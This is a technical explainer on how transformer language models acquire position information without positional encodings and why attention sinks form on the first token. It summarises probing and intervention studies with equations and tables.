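The causal mask alone is not enough to put position information in the residual stream. If every token in a text is the same, a model with a purely relative scheme has the same vector at every position in every layer. This applies to rotary embedding, T5, ALiBi and NoPE.

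The proof goes layer by layer. The vectors start out equal, because they are copies of one embedding. Suppose they all equal $x$ when they enter some layer. A head with output-value product $W_{OV}$ then adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x = W_{OV}\, x$$

at position $i$, because the attention weights sum to 1. The attention pattern may differ between positions, but an average of identical vectors is the same whatever the weights. Normalization and feed-forward layers process each position separately, so they also give equal results. The vectors are therefore equal when they enter the next layer.

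This result does not apply to GPT-2 because its position vectors make the starting vectors unequal, so running the model on one repeated word shows its extended positional embeddings. In a rotary model, the same experiment would reveal no position information unless a different token came first. The result also does not apply to models that rotate their values, since the averaged vectors then differ, or to linear attention layers whose weights do not sum to 1.

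Position information in the other models therefore has to come from differences between tokens. A start token provides one such difference, and the variety of ordinary text provides others. An average over many different tokens varies less than an average over a few. If the token vectors are orthogonal and have equal length, the average of $t$ of them is shorter than each vector by a factor of $\sqrt{t}$, so the length of a head's output is another possible clue to position.

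### Probes of models without positional encoding

*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv et al., 2022) compares language models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. The model without positional encodings (NoPE) reached a perplexity of 13.10, close to the 13.05 of the model with learned position vectors. The model with ALiBi reached 12.51.

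At each layer, a two-layer network was trained to predict a token's position out of 1,024, and its average error was measured. Always guessing the middle of the text would give an average error of 256 positions. The probe of the NoPE model started at chance level but could detect position within four layers. By the middle of the network, its error was about the same as for the model with learned position vectors. It was also more accurate than the probe of the ALiBi model, perhaps because ALiBi's steeper heads pass on so little from the first token. In all the models, much of the position information disappeared in the last layers. The probe was most accurate near the start of the text, as expected from the shrinking differences in $1/t$.

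To test whether position matters to the NoPE model, Haviv and colleagues picked a token at random and shuffled all the tokens before it. The average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11, which is no better than a uniform guess over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (a loss of 10.8). The model therefore depends on word order. The result is weaker evidence that the model uses the absolute positions that the probe decoded, because shuffling also breaks up phrases.

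Results from masked language models, which fill in missing words and have no causal mask, support the idea that the causal mask is the source of position information in models without positional encoding. Without positional encoding, a masked language model had a perplexity of 147, compared with about 4 for the same design with any of the three encodings tested.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* examines which property of the vectors contains the position in small six-layer models trained on tasks such as reversing a string of digits. For each token, the researchers compared pairs of earlier tokens and counted how often the nearer one had the more similar vector. In trained models, this happened 96 to 98 percent of the time after the second layer and 76 to 85 percent after the sixth, compared with about 50 percent by chance. Ranking positions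 by the spread of each vector's entries, a measure of the vector's length, worked less well, scoring between 43 and 85 percent after the sixth layer, depending on the task.

The probes had to predict positions in inputs of 32 tokens. They were trained on the digits 5 to 9 and tested on 0 to 4, so that a probe could not succeed by memorizing particular tokens. In almost every layer, the most useful input was a single number, the similarity between a token's vector and the last token's. In untrained models, the complete vector gave the worst results, although one can calculate its length from it. The probe apparently learned directions specific to the training digits. A probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that position information is absent. Information that lies in the relation between two vectors may be easier for an attention head to use than for a probe that sees one vector at a time.

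### Averaging over many texts

Averaging gives a more direct picture than a probe. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, ran models on several thousand texts and split the residual-stream vector at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

$$x_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions. The position part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ over all texts, minus $\mu$. The context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over all positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$, and tends to reflect the topic. The residual term contains the rest, including much of the token-specific information.

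The table gives averages over the layers of each model on web text. Relative size is the largest singular value of the position parts divided by the largest singular value of all the vectors after subtracting $\mu$.

| Model | Positional scheme | Relative size of position part | Estimated dimensions | Cosine between position and context parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned vectors | 0.84 | 11.4 | 0.05 |
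| BERT | Learned vectors | 0.78 | 12.5 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 0.30 | 10.2 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | Rotary | 0.14 | 9.4 | 0.19 |

The position part is much larger in the models with position vectors, but BLOOM and Llama 2 also have one, even though their schemes add nothing to the residual stream. In many models, the first token's vector is far longer than any other, so the first position alone may account for some of the position part's size.

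Song and Zhong describe the position and context parts as nearly orthogonal. This is clearest in GPT-2 and BERT. In BLOOM and Llama 2, the cosines between the two parts are above the roughly 0.1 they report for random vectors, so removing the position part could also remove some information about the topic.

The average at each position could also reflect content, since documents often begin with a title or a name. To check whether the structure depends on ordinary text, Song and Zhong ran BLOOM on random tokens. The position part still occupied about ten dimensions and changed smoothly along the sequence.

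The split extends the four-term expansion of GPT-2's first-layer scores to any layer, with averaged parts in place of the original embeddings and position vectors. In GPT-2, heads that attended to neighbouring tokens did so mainly through the position-position term. Induction heads matched tokens through the terms without position, which suggests that they compare tokens instead of attending at fixed distances. These results show which terms contribute to a score, but Song and Zhong did not test how removing the parts changes the model's output.

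### Removing and stretching the position part

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) ran such interventions in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*. They continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, in several versions, including one with rotary embedding and one with no positional encoding. They then averaged the vectors at each position over 32,000 samples.

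After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct averages. By the seventh layer, the averages were spread out along the whole text. To see whether the first tokens were the source, Dong and colleagues removed parts of these tokens from the attention computation. They then compared the averages at positions after 256 with the original ones, using cosine similarity:

| Part removed | NoPE: similarity | NoPE: perplexity | Rotary: similarity | Rotary: perplexity |
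|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 7.56 | 1 | 6.06 |
| Position part, tokens 1–4 | −0.18 | over 1,000 | 0.17 | over 1,000 |
| Position part and overall mean, tokens 1–4 | −0.18 | over 1,000 | 0.85 | 12.28 |
| Everything but position and mean, tokens 1–4 | 1.00 | 8.20 | 1.00 | 6.63 |
| Position part, tokens 4–256 | 0.90 | 10.23 | 0.99 | 6.11 |

In the NoPE model, later tokens clearly depend on the position part of the first few tokens. This is expected from the proof for identical tokens, since a model with no other source of position needs a distinctive reference point.

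The rotary results are harder to interpret because removing only the position part did far more damage than removing it together with the mean, possibly because many heads attend strongly to the first tokens. If the mean stays in place, these heads add an ordinary average vector to every later token instead of the unusual vector they normally read. This may explain the collapse in the second row. In the third row, similarity stays at 0.85, which suggests that the rotary model can form most of its position information without the first four tokens.

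Another experiment shows that the NoPE model uses the position part. The model was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and its perplexity exceeded 1,000 on books cut to 4,096 tokens. Dong and colleagues stretched the averaged position parts to cover twice as many positions and inserted them at the fourth layer for all but the first four tokens. Perplexity at 4,096 tokens fell to 15.6, although at 2,048 tokens it rose from 11.9 to 13.5. They changed only the position part, so the original failure must have come largely from position values that did not occur in training.

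In a NoPE model whose tokens could attend only to the previous 512, position information spread more slowly. With each layer, 512 more positions gained a distinct average hidden state. Tokens beyond these positions all had nearly the same average because information from the start of the text had not yet reached them.

### Position neurons

Feed-forward layers also process position. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of models with learned position vectors. They recorded whether each neuron was active at each of 2,048 positions in encyclopedia articles, maths problems and code. If $f_t$ is the share of texts in which a neuron is active at position $t$, and $f$ is its overall share, the mutual information between activity and position is

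$$I = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ f_t \log \frac{f_t}{f} + (1 - f_t) \log \frac{1 - f_t}{1 - f} \right] .$$

A neuron counted as positional if $I$ was above 0.05. This threshold is fairly low, since a neuron active two thirds of the time in the first half of the text and one third of the time in the second half would just pass it.

Some neurons switched on and off at the same positions in all three kinds of text, so their activity depended on position alone. In the smallest OPT model, which has 125 million parameters, the second layer had ten positional neurons whose ranges together covered the whole text, with none redundant. Larger models relied less on such clear-cut ranges. Because OPT receives position vectors at the input, these neurons show how a model converts position into a more usable form, but they are not evidence that position can emerge without an encoding.

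### Counting characters towards a line break

The most complete account of a position variable inside a large model describes position in characters instead of tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. To break a line in the right place, the model has to determine how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are and whether the next word fits.

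When the residual stream after the second layer was averaged for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variation. Probes trained to identify the exact count had a typical error of five characters.

Two interventions showed that the model uses this curve. Deleting the six dimensions substantially raised the loss only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the count within those dimensions without altering the text changed whether the model predicted a break.

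The first-layer heads that build the count use a form of dilution, with the last line break in place of the start token. One head attends to the line break for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over more recent ones, so less attention to the break indicates a longer line. The head also corrects its estimate for the lengths of the tokens it attends to. Other heads shift their attention at different distances from the break, and the sum of the heads' outputs forms the curve. Five such heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

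Later heads compare the count with the line width, which the model stores at line-break tokens on a second curve. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and an equal width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After multiplication by $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the similarity is close to 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. The head's query-key matrix rotates one curve along the other, so the head attends to the line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads shift the curves by different amounts because one head alone could not distinguish, for example, 5 remaining characters from 17.

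This works like selecting an offset with sinusoidal vectors. As with GPT-2's position vectors, such a peak would not be possible if the values were spaced along a single direction.

Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to predict an error. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which appear in code diffs. Inserting these characters into ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction.

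### Why a curve becomes many features

A dictionary of sparse features represents this curve with several features. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. The ranges overlap and get wider for larger counts, and usually two or three features are active at once.

A feature's strength cannot be negative, so a single feature represents only a ray. Representing a curve that turns through several dimensions takes features along its length, with neighbouring features combining to represent the points between them. On a circle of radius 1, three features 120 degrees apart can represent every point, but a point midway between two of them requires a strength of 1 from each, or 2 in total. With ten features, 36 degrees apart, the midway point requires 0.53 from each, or 1.05 in total. Training that penalizes total strength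 therefore favours more features. In six dimensions, the curve also bends away from the plane of any two distant features, so wide gaps cause reconstruction errors.

Gurnee and colleagues found similar ranges in dictionaries of three sizes, so the larger dictionaries did not cut the curve into ever smaller pieces. Some features did split according to line width.

The fragmentation adds work for circuit analysis. The line width has its own family of features, so expanding a score into feature pairs gives many separate products for what is geometrically one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues still needed the features to find the mechanism. They had first tried probes and interventions alone and made little progress, partly because they did not know which quantities to look for.

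Earlier dictionary work, which Gurnee and colleagues cite, found periodic features for absolute token position. More recent work has continued with character counts. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the line-break study on open models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how well a linear probe recovered the character count at the best layer, and how often the model predicted a line break where one was due:

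| Model | Best probe $R^2$ | Line breaks predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.87 | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 62.5% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.72 | 63.8% |
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 12–20%, depending on size |

GPT-2 is the only one of these models with position vectors in its residual stream, and it does worst. Its vectors encode position in tokens, which vary in length, so they don't measure how full a line is. T-Tech suggests that the models' training data matters more than their size.

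In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B, the activation of dictionary features again rose to a peak and then fell along the line. One Llama feature peaked at about 62 characters, and the peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive features covered almost the whole line. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often omitted their connection to position. Because the experiment used a single line width, the number of characters since the last break also determined the number remaining, so the experiment cannot show which of the two a feature tracks.

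### Two routes for position in a rotary score

Position can therefore affect a rotary score twice, through the rotation and through the vectors. Let $c_i$ now stand for everything in a later-layer vector except its position part $p_i$. The score is

$$s_{ij} = (c_i + p_i)^T\, W(n)\, (c_j + p_j) .$$

All four terms of the attention score contain the rotation, and three also contain a position part. For fixed query and key vectors, a rotary score depends only on the offset. If the vectors change with position, the same two words at the same distance can have different scores in different parts of the text.

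In the rotary "bark" head, "dogs" scores 1.08 when it is one step back. Suppose an earlier head has written $1/t$ into the residual stream, and $W_K$ uses it to add $4/t$ to the second coordinate of the key at position $t$. If $W_Q$ ignores this signal, the score becomes

$$1.08 + \frac{5.53}{t} .$$

This is 3.84 if "dogs" is at position 2 and 1.14 if it is at position 100. A table calculated from token embeddings and $W(1)$ would give 1.08 in both cases.

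Dong and colleagues found evidence of this second route in their rotary TinyLlama. When they removed the position parts from the queries and keys of a head in the fifth layer, its attention declined less with distance, even with the rotation still in place. Many other heads showed similar results. A distance preference in a later layer may therefore not be due to rotation. Models may vary in how much they use the second route, since a small model with both rotary embedding and added position vectors stopped depending on those vectors after its second layer.

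The size of the position part doesn't reliably show how important it is. It is small in Llama 2, but a head can amplify a weak signal. Haiku's heads, for example, raise the similarity between a count and a line width from 0.25 to almost 1. A better test is to calculate a head's scores with and without the averaged position parts, using the correct $W(n)$ for each offset.

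## Attention sinks on the first token

In the fourth to eleventh of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, tokens in the second half of a 40-token text place an average of 56 percent of their attention on the first token. This happens in ordinary prose, maths problems and computer code, so the first token is an attention sink whatever its content. Most language models have such a sink, often on a special start token that the software adds to every text. The sink's attention scores are among the highest in the model and are easy to mistake for content matching.

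### How common sinks are

To measure sinks, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, average the attention that a head gives the first token over all $T$ queries in a text:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i1} .$$

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* counts a head as a sink head if $\alpha$, its average attention to the first token, exceeds 0.3, usually over a text of $T = 64$ tokens. A head that attended evenly to all available tokens would have an $\alpha$ of 0.07. A model's sink rate is the share of its heads above the threshold. On natural text, it is 77 percent in GPT-2 XL, 92 percent in Llama 2 7B and 99 percent in Llama 3 8B. Sinks also appear in a model with only 14 million parameters. The sink rate tends to fall as texts get longer, so it is comparable only between texts of equal length.

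### A place for unused attention

The usual explanation starts with the softmax, which makes each query's attention weights sum to 1. A head that links verbs to their subjects has no subject to look for when the current token is a comma, but it still has to distribute all its attention. If 100 tokens have equal scores, the head adds the average of their value vectors, which is mostly noise, to the residual stream.

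An attention sink lets a head add almost nothing to the output when there is nothing to fetch. Suppose the start token scores 8 and the other 99 tokens score 0. The start token then receives 97 percent of the attention, and if its value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. The head can still fetch information from another token if that token scores high enough. For example, if one of the 99 scored 12 instead of 0, it would receive 98 percent of the attention.

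*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that when a task requires a head to do nothing until a trigger appears, any softmax model with low error must attend strongly to a sink from non-trigger positions. A one-layer softmax model trained on such a task did so, while one with ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to 1, solved it with almost no attention on the first token.

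Gu and colleagues found the same dependence in small language models. With the softmax, 18 percent of heads had a sink. Replacing the softmax with unnormalized sigmoids reduced the rate to 0.4 percent, and dividing the sigmoids by their sum raised it to 30 percent. At 1 billion parameters, the rate was 45 percent with the softmax and 2.5 percent with unnormalized sigmoids, and the sigmoid model's loss was slightly higher (3.10 compared with 3.07).

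In another experiment, every head had an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. The sink moved completely from the first token to this key in every head. When the extra value vector was instead fixed at a length of 20, the heads put little attention on the extra key and the sink returned to the first token. This supports the idea that a good sink contributes little to the output.

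### A long vector with a short key

The first token's residual-stream vector is unusually long. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured its length in Llama-3.2-3B. The length grows from 1.1 at the embedding to 20 after the first layer and 594 by the sixth, stays there through most of the network and falls to 248 at the end. In the middle of the network, the vector is about 14 times as long as those of typical later tokens.

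A few very large coordinates, known as massive activations, account for nearly all of the length of the first token's vector. Normalization rescales every vector before it reaches an attention head, so this length does not directly raise the attention score. However, the massive activations still dominate after rescaling and the other coordinates are close to zero, so the vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the first token is.

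Each head can then turn that one direction into a suitable key and value. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's keys and values are shorter than those of other tokens. The first token gets high attention scores because the angle between its key and most queries is nearly zero. *SinkRouter* (2026) also reports that the start token's keys are short and form a cluster well apart from other tokens' keys.

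Because of the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends only on that token and is easy to calculate. If the model always begins with the same start token, that token's vector at each layer is the same in every text. Ruscio and colleagues confirmed this on eight prompts and found exactly zero variation.

### One token repeated

Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters with different positional schemes, and all of them developed sinks. The sink rate was 18 percent with rotary embedding, 20 percent without positional encoding, 21 percent with ALiBi and 33 percent with either learned or sinusoidal position vectors. Sinks therefore do not require any particular scheme, but heads may detect the first token in different ways.

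A text that consists of one repeated token removes every difference in content. The table shows the sink rates that Gu and colleagues measured, in percent:

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0 |

When a text repeats a single token, GPT-2 keeps most of its sinks because its position vectors still distinguish the first token. The other three models use rotary embedding, so all positions in such a text have identical vectors. Every token then has the massive activations that normally mark the first one, and attention spreads out among them. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast in attention maps, where GPT-2 kept its sink while Llama 2 and BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, lost theirs.

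On such a text, a head without positional encoding spreads its attention evenly, and an ALiBi head gives the first token the least. For rotary heads, Gu and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the attention to any one of $t$ repeated tokens,

$$a_{tj} \le \frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi} + t - 1} ,$$

where $\xi$ is the product of the query's and key's lengths, after the usual scaling. If $\xi$ is 2, no token can receive more than 5 percent at $t = 1{,}000$. If it is 5, the bound is 96 percent and rules out very little, so the measured zeros are better evidence than the proof.

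In GPT-2 XL, Gu and colleagues swapped the first position vector with others before the first layer, using repeated tokens as input. Swapping it with the fifth reduced the sink rate at the first position from 62 to 1.4 percent and produced a rate of 58 percent at the fifth. Swapping it with the twentieth moved most of the sink to the twentieth position, so the sink in this model follows the first position vector.

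### The sink circuit in GPT-2

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* traces how this vector produces high scores in the 124-million-parameter model. The main part comes from the query bias $b_Q$, which adds this term to every score:

$$\Delta_j = b_Q^T W_K\, x_j .$$

The term is a bonus for certain keys, whatever the query. The bonus for the first position arises in these steps:

1. The first feed-forward layer turns the first position vector into a vector with three huge coordinates out of 768.
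2. In later layers, $W_K^T b_Q$, the vector of weights that the bonus gives to each residual-stream coordinate, has unusually large entries at those three coordinates.
3. Multiplying the two gives the first position a much larger bonus than any other.

To test this account, the researchers changed one component at a time and measured the average attention to the first position:

| Change | Attention to the first position |
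|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Query biases set to zero | 25.1% |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 1.7% |
| All position vectors removed | 9.9% |
| All feed-forward layers skipped | 28.3% |
| Key weights for the three large coordinates set to zero | 36.7% |
| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | 56.3% |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 56.1% |

Replacing the first position's position vector removes the attention sink entirely. The baseline for this comparison is evenly spread attention, which would give the first position about 3.4 percent at these lengths. Deleting the token's own embedding has no effect, so the sink depends on the position vector rather than the token.

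Two further tests swapped position signals between the first two positions in the output of the first feed-forward layer. Swapping the transformed position vectors reduced the attention to 3.5 percent, but swapping the directions of the original ones left it at 55.7 percent. Exchanging the original vectors did move the sink in GPT-2 XL, because that swap took place before the first layer and the feed-forward layer then transformed the exchanged vectors. In these two tests, the swap came after that transformation.

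The evidence for the other components is less complete. Almost half of the sink remains without query biases, so the rest of the query must also raise attention to the first key. Skipping all the feed-forward layers disrupts the whole model, so it provides little evidence about the role of the first one. The circuit is specific to GPT-2, since Llama models have strong sinks without query biases or position vectors.

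A weight-based analysis that multiplies the original first position vector by a later head's $W_{QK}$ would therefore miss most of the sink. To capture it, the analysis must pass the vector through the first feed-forward layer and include the query bias.

### Does the rotation favour the first token?

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) argue in *What are you sinking?* that in rotary models, which have no position vector to transform, the rotation distinguishes the first token. The rotation angle is zero at position 0, so the first key is unchanged while all later keys are rotated. They describe this as a computational advantage that leads training to make the first token the origin of a shared coordinate system.

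The argument omits the query's rotation. Rotary scores depend on position only through the offset, so the same matrix $W(n)$ applies to the first key as to any other key $n$ steps before the query. In the rotary version of "only dogs bark", the score from "bark" to "only" is 1.33 with positions 0, 1 and 2. If the numbering started at 100, "only" would turn by 100 radians and "bark" by 102, and the score would still be 1.33. The attention pattern would be the same even though no key would have the identity rotation.

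Ruscio and colleagues (2026) start from this property and look for the source of absolute position in the causal mask and the residual stream.

The earlier paper also predicts that slower rotation weakens the first token's advantage, so that several tokens act as sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) compared 11 model families with rotary bases from 10,000 to 500,000. QwQ and several generations of Qwen had additional sinks, as predicted, but CodeLlama and several other families with very large bases did not. Even the results that match the prediction do not show that the identity rotation is responsible, since a larger base changes the scores at every offset.

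Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested the claim directly in September 2026. They gave the first key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position, in texts of 64 tokens without a start token, and left the queries alone. The sink rate hardly changed in four of the five models and rose in Mistral, as the middle columns of this table show:

| Model | First position, normal | First key's rotation changed | Position 16, normal | Position 16 attends only to itself |
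|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.1% | 92.7% | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.2% | 91.3% | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7% | 79.3% | 0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 73.4% | 75.5% | 0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.4% | 15.3% | 3.7% | 15.1% |

This is good evidence against a special role for the identity rotation, but it does not show that rotation has no effect on sinks. A pair that turns by 0.001 radians per token rotates less than 4 degrees over 64 tokens, so the change barely affected the slow pairs. Some heads, such as the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, rely on those pairs to identify the start token.

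### A token that can attend only to itself

Kiya and colleagues propose that the causal mask makes the first token distinguishable from later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so each head's output there is a single value vector, while at later positions it is usually a mixture of several. To reproduce this condition elsewhere, they forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself in every layer. A sink appeared there in all five models, though only a weak one in Mistral, as the last column of the table shows. Massive activations appeared too. Applying the restriction in just the first three layers produced at least 90 percent of the effect, while applying it in middle or late layers produced almost none.

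The cause could be the attention pattern or the unmixed output that results from it. Texts made of one repeated token help distinguish these explanations, because averaging identical value vectors gives an unmixed output however the attention is spread. On such texts, Llama-3.2-3B had massive activations at every position. When Kiya and colleagues inserted one different token near the start, the massive activations disappeared from the later positions, where heads now mixed two kinds of value vector. The first position's sink rate rose from zero to between 69 and 80 percent.

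Llama-2 and Qwen2 gave similar results. The effect was weak in Mistral and almost absent in Pythia-1B, where the rate stayed below 1 percent. Pythia-1B has a strong sink on ordinary text, so an unmixed output is apparently not enough to explain the sink in that model.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, describe how Llama models use this cue. The first layer's attention produces a distinctive output at the first position, and the feed-forward layers of the first two layers amplify it into a long vector with a fixed direction. Part of the cue may be the length of the attention output. If all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine similarity $c$ with some shared direction, the expected squared length of their weighted average is

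$$c^2 + (1 - c^2) \sum_j a_{ij}^2 .$$

The sum equals 1 when all the attention is on one token, as it must be at the first position, and is smaller otherwise. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average length was 0.87 at the first position, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the sixty-fifth. The first two lengths are so close that length alone seems a poor way to tell those positions apart, and the direction of the output probably helps.

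Rotary models can also recognize the start token by its embedding. When Peng and colleagues removed the start token from Llama-3.1-8B's input, the sink rate over all layers fell only from 93.7 to 89.4 percent, and from the third layer onwards it did not change. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the rate fell from 87 to 2 percent. Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's dependence on the start token to attention windows, which prevent distant tokens from attending to the first position during training.

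Moving the start token confirms that there are two routes to a sink. When Kiya and colleagues swapped the start token with the token at position 16, Llama-2-7B had sinks at both positions, with rates of 92 percent at the first and 76 percent at the sixteenth. In Mistral, most of the sink moved with the start token.

Ruscio and colleagues (2026) also found that a sink follows the start token when it moves to a later position. However, they report that replacing the start token with a random uncommon word removes the first-position sink in Llama-3.2-1B. Peng and colleagues found a sink rate of 79 percent in the same model without a start token, and Kiya and colleagues found similar rates in two other Llama models. The discrepancy is unexplained, but most of the evidence suggests that a sink can form on any first token in Llama models.

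These interventions cover only rotary models. The causal mask works the same way in models with ALiBi or no positional encoding, so the same cue is available to them, but whether they use it remains to be tested.

### Learned sink terms and gates

Some recent designs provide a place for unused attention. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open models, each head has a learned number $\beta$ that competes with the attention scores:

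$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{\beta} + \sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}} .$$

As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, the model discards the share of attention that goes to $\beta$ before it averages the value vectors. The weights on real tokens can therefore sum to less than 1.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as calculating an ordinary softmax and multiplying all its weights by

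$$g_i = \frac{Z_i}{Z_i + e^{\beta}} , \qquad Z_i = \sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}} .$$

In "only dogs bark" without positional encoding, the last token's scores are −1, 2 and 1, so $Z_i$ is 10.5. With $\beta = 4$, the learned term multiplies each attention weight, and therefore the head's output, by $g_i = 0.16$. "Dogs" receives 11 percent of the attention instead of 70.5 percent, but the head still favours the same tokens, with "dogs" receiving 2.7 times as much as "bark".

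The term also adds some positional information. In a text of one repeated token, $Z_i$ grows with the number of available tokens. If all scores and $\beta$ are zero, $g_i$ is 1/2 at the first position, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The proof that repeated tokens have identical vectors requires weights that sum to 1, so it no longer applies. This may be why Fu and colleagues found that gpt-oss keeps its first-token sink on repeated tokens, unlike Llama 2 and BLOOM.

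A learned term does not necessarily replace the sink on the first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that gpt-oss 20B still has massive activations at its start token. The model's sinks are stronger in layers that see the whole text than in layers with local windows. The paper suggests that the model still uses the start token to add a constant vector, which the learned term cannot do because it has no value vector.

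*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a model trained with the same kind of term. The term absorbed most of the unused attention in some heads, but other heads kept using the first token. Perplexity did not clearly improve, and MiniMax left the term out of its final design. Gu and colleagues trained small models in which an extra key with a zero value vector absorbed the sink completely. That key's score varies with the query, while $\beta$ is the same for all queries, which might explain part of the difference.

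Gates seem to remove the sink more reliably. In gated attention, an additional layer calculates factors that can shrink a head's output, so the output can be small without a sink. In 1-billion-parameter models trained by Peng and colleagues, gating reduced the sink rate from 54 to 0.5 percent and raised the average benchmark score from 52.3 to 54.6. But reserving separate residual-stream coordinates for the first token raised the sink rate to 71 percent and gave the same benchmark score, so the sink is not obviously harmful.

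Fu and colleagues instead subtract a learned amount from each softmax weight and set negative results to zero. At the initial setting, a head that attends evenly to every token has no output.

### Reading scores in a model with sinks

Suppose a head has these scores, and other tokens are negligible:

| Query | Key: start token | Key: "dogs" | Attention to the start token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 6 | 0 | 99.8% |
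| "bark" | 6 | 9 | 4.7% |

The start token scores 6 for both queries, so its score contains no information about either of them, even though the first row alone makes the head seem to match "the" with the start of the text. Another token must score above 6 to receive most of the attention, and only "dogs" does so, when the query is "bark". Distinguishing a default from a match requires comparing the score both with the scores of other keys for the same query and with the scores of the same key for other queries.

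In models with a fixed start token, this threshold is fairly easy to calculate at any depth, because running the model once on the start token alone gives its residual-stream vector at every layer. A table of scores that used the token's embedding in later layers would be badly wrong, since the actual vector there points in a different direction. In rotary heads, the calculation also needs $W(n)$, because the offset to the first token grows with position in the text.

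Sinks can also affect summaries of $W_{QK}$. According to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), a head can produce the sink's high attention score through one dominant singular direction. The leading singular vectors of such a head would reflect its default attention to the first token, and its content matching might appear only in the singular vectors with smaller singular values.

A head that attends to a sink may still be active. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* distinguishes sinks with near-zero value vectors from broadcast sinks, whose value vectors carry information to many positions. In Qwen-2.5-3B, which has no fixed start token, Ruscio and colleagues found two heads whose outputs depended strongly on the first word. The identity of that word explained 91 percent of the variation along one head's main output direction and 86 percent along the other's. One should therefore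 multiply the first token's vector by the value and output matrices before assuming that the attention is unused.

Interventions on the sink need similar care. In the 100-token example, the sink leaves 3 percent of the attention for the other tokens. If a researcher sets the sink's weight to zero and rescales the other weights to add up to 1, the other tokens' contribution becomes about 31 times larger. Any change in the model's behaviour might then come from this added noise rather than from losing the information at the first token. Setting the weight to zero without rescaling avoids this problem.
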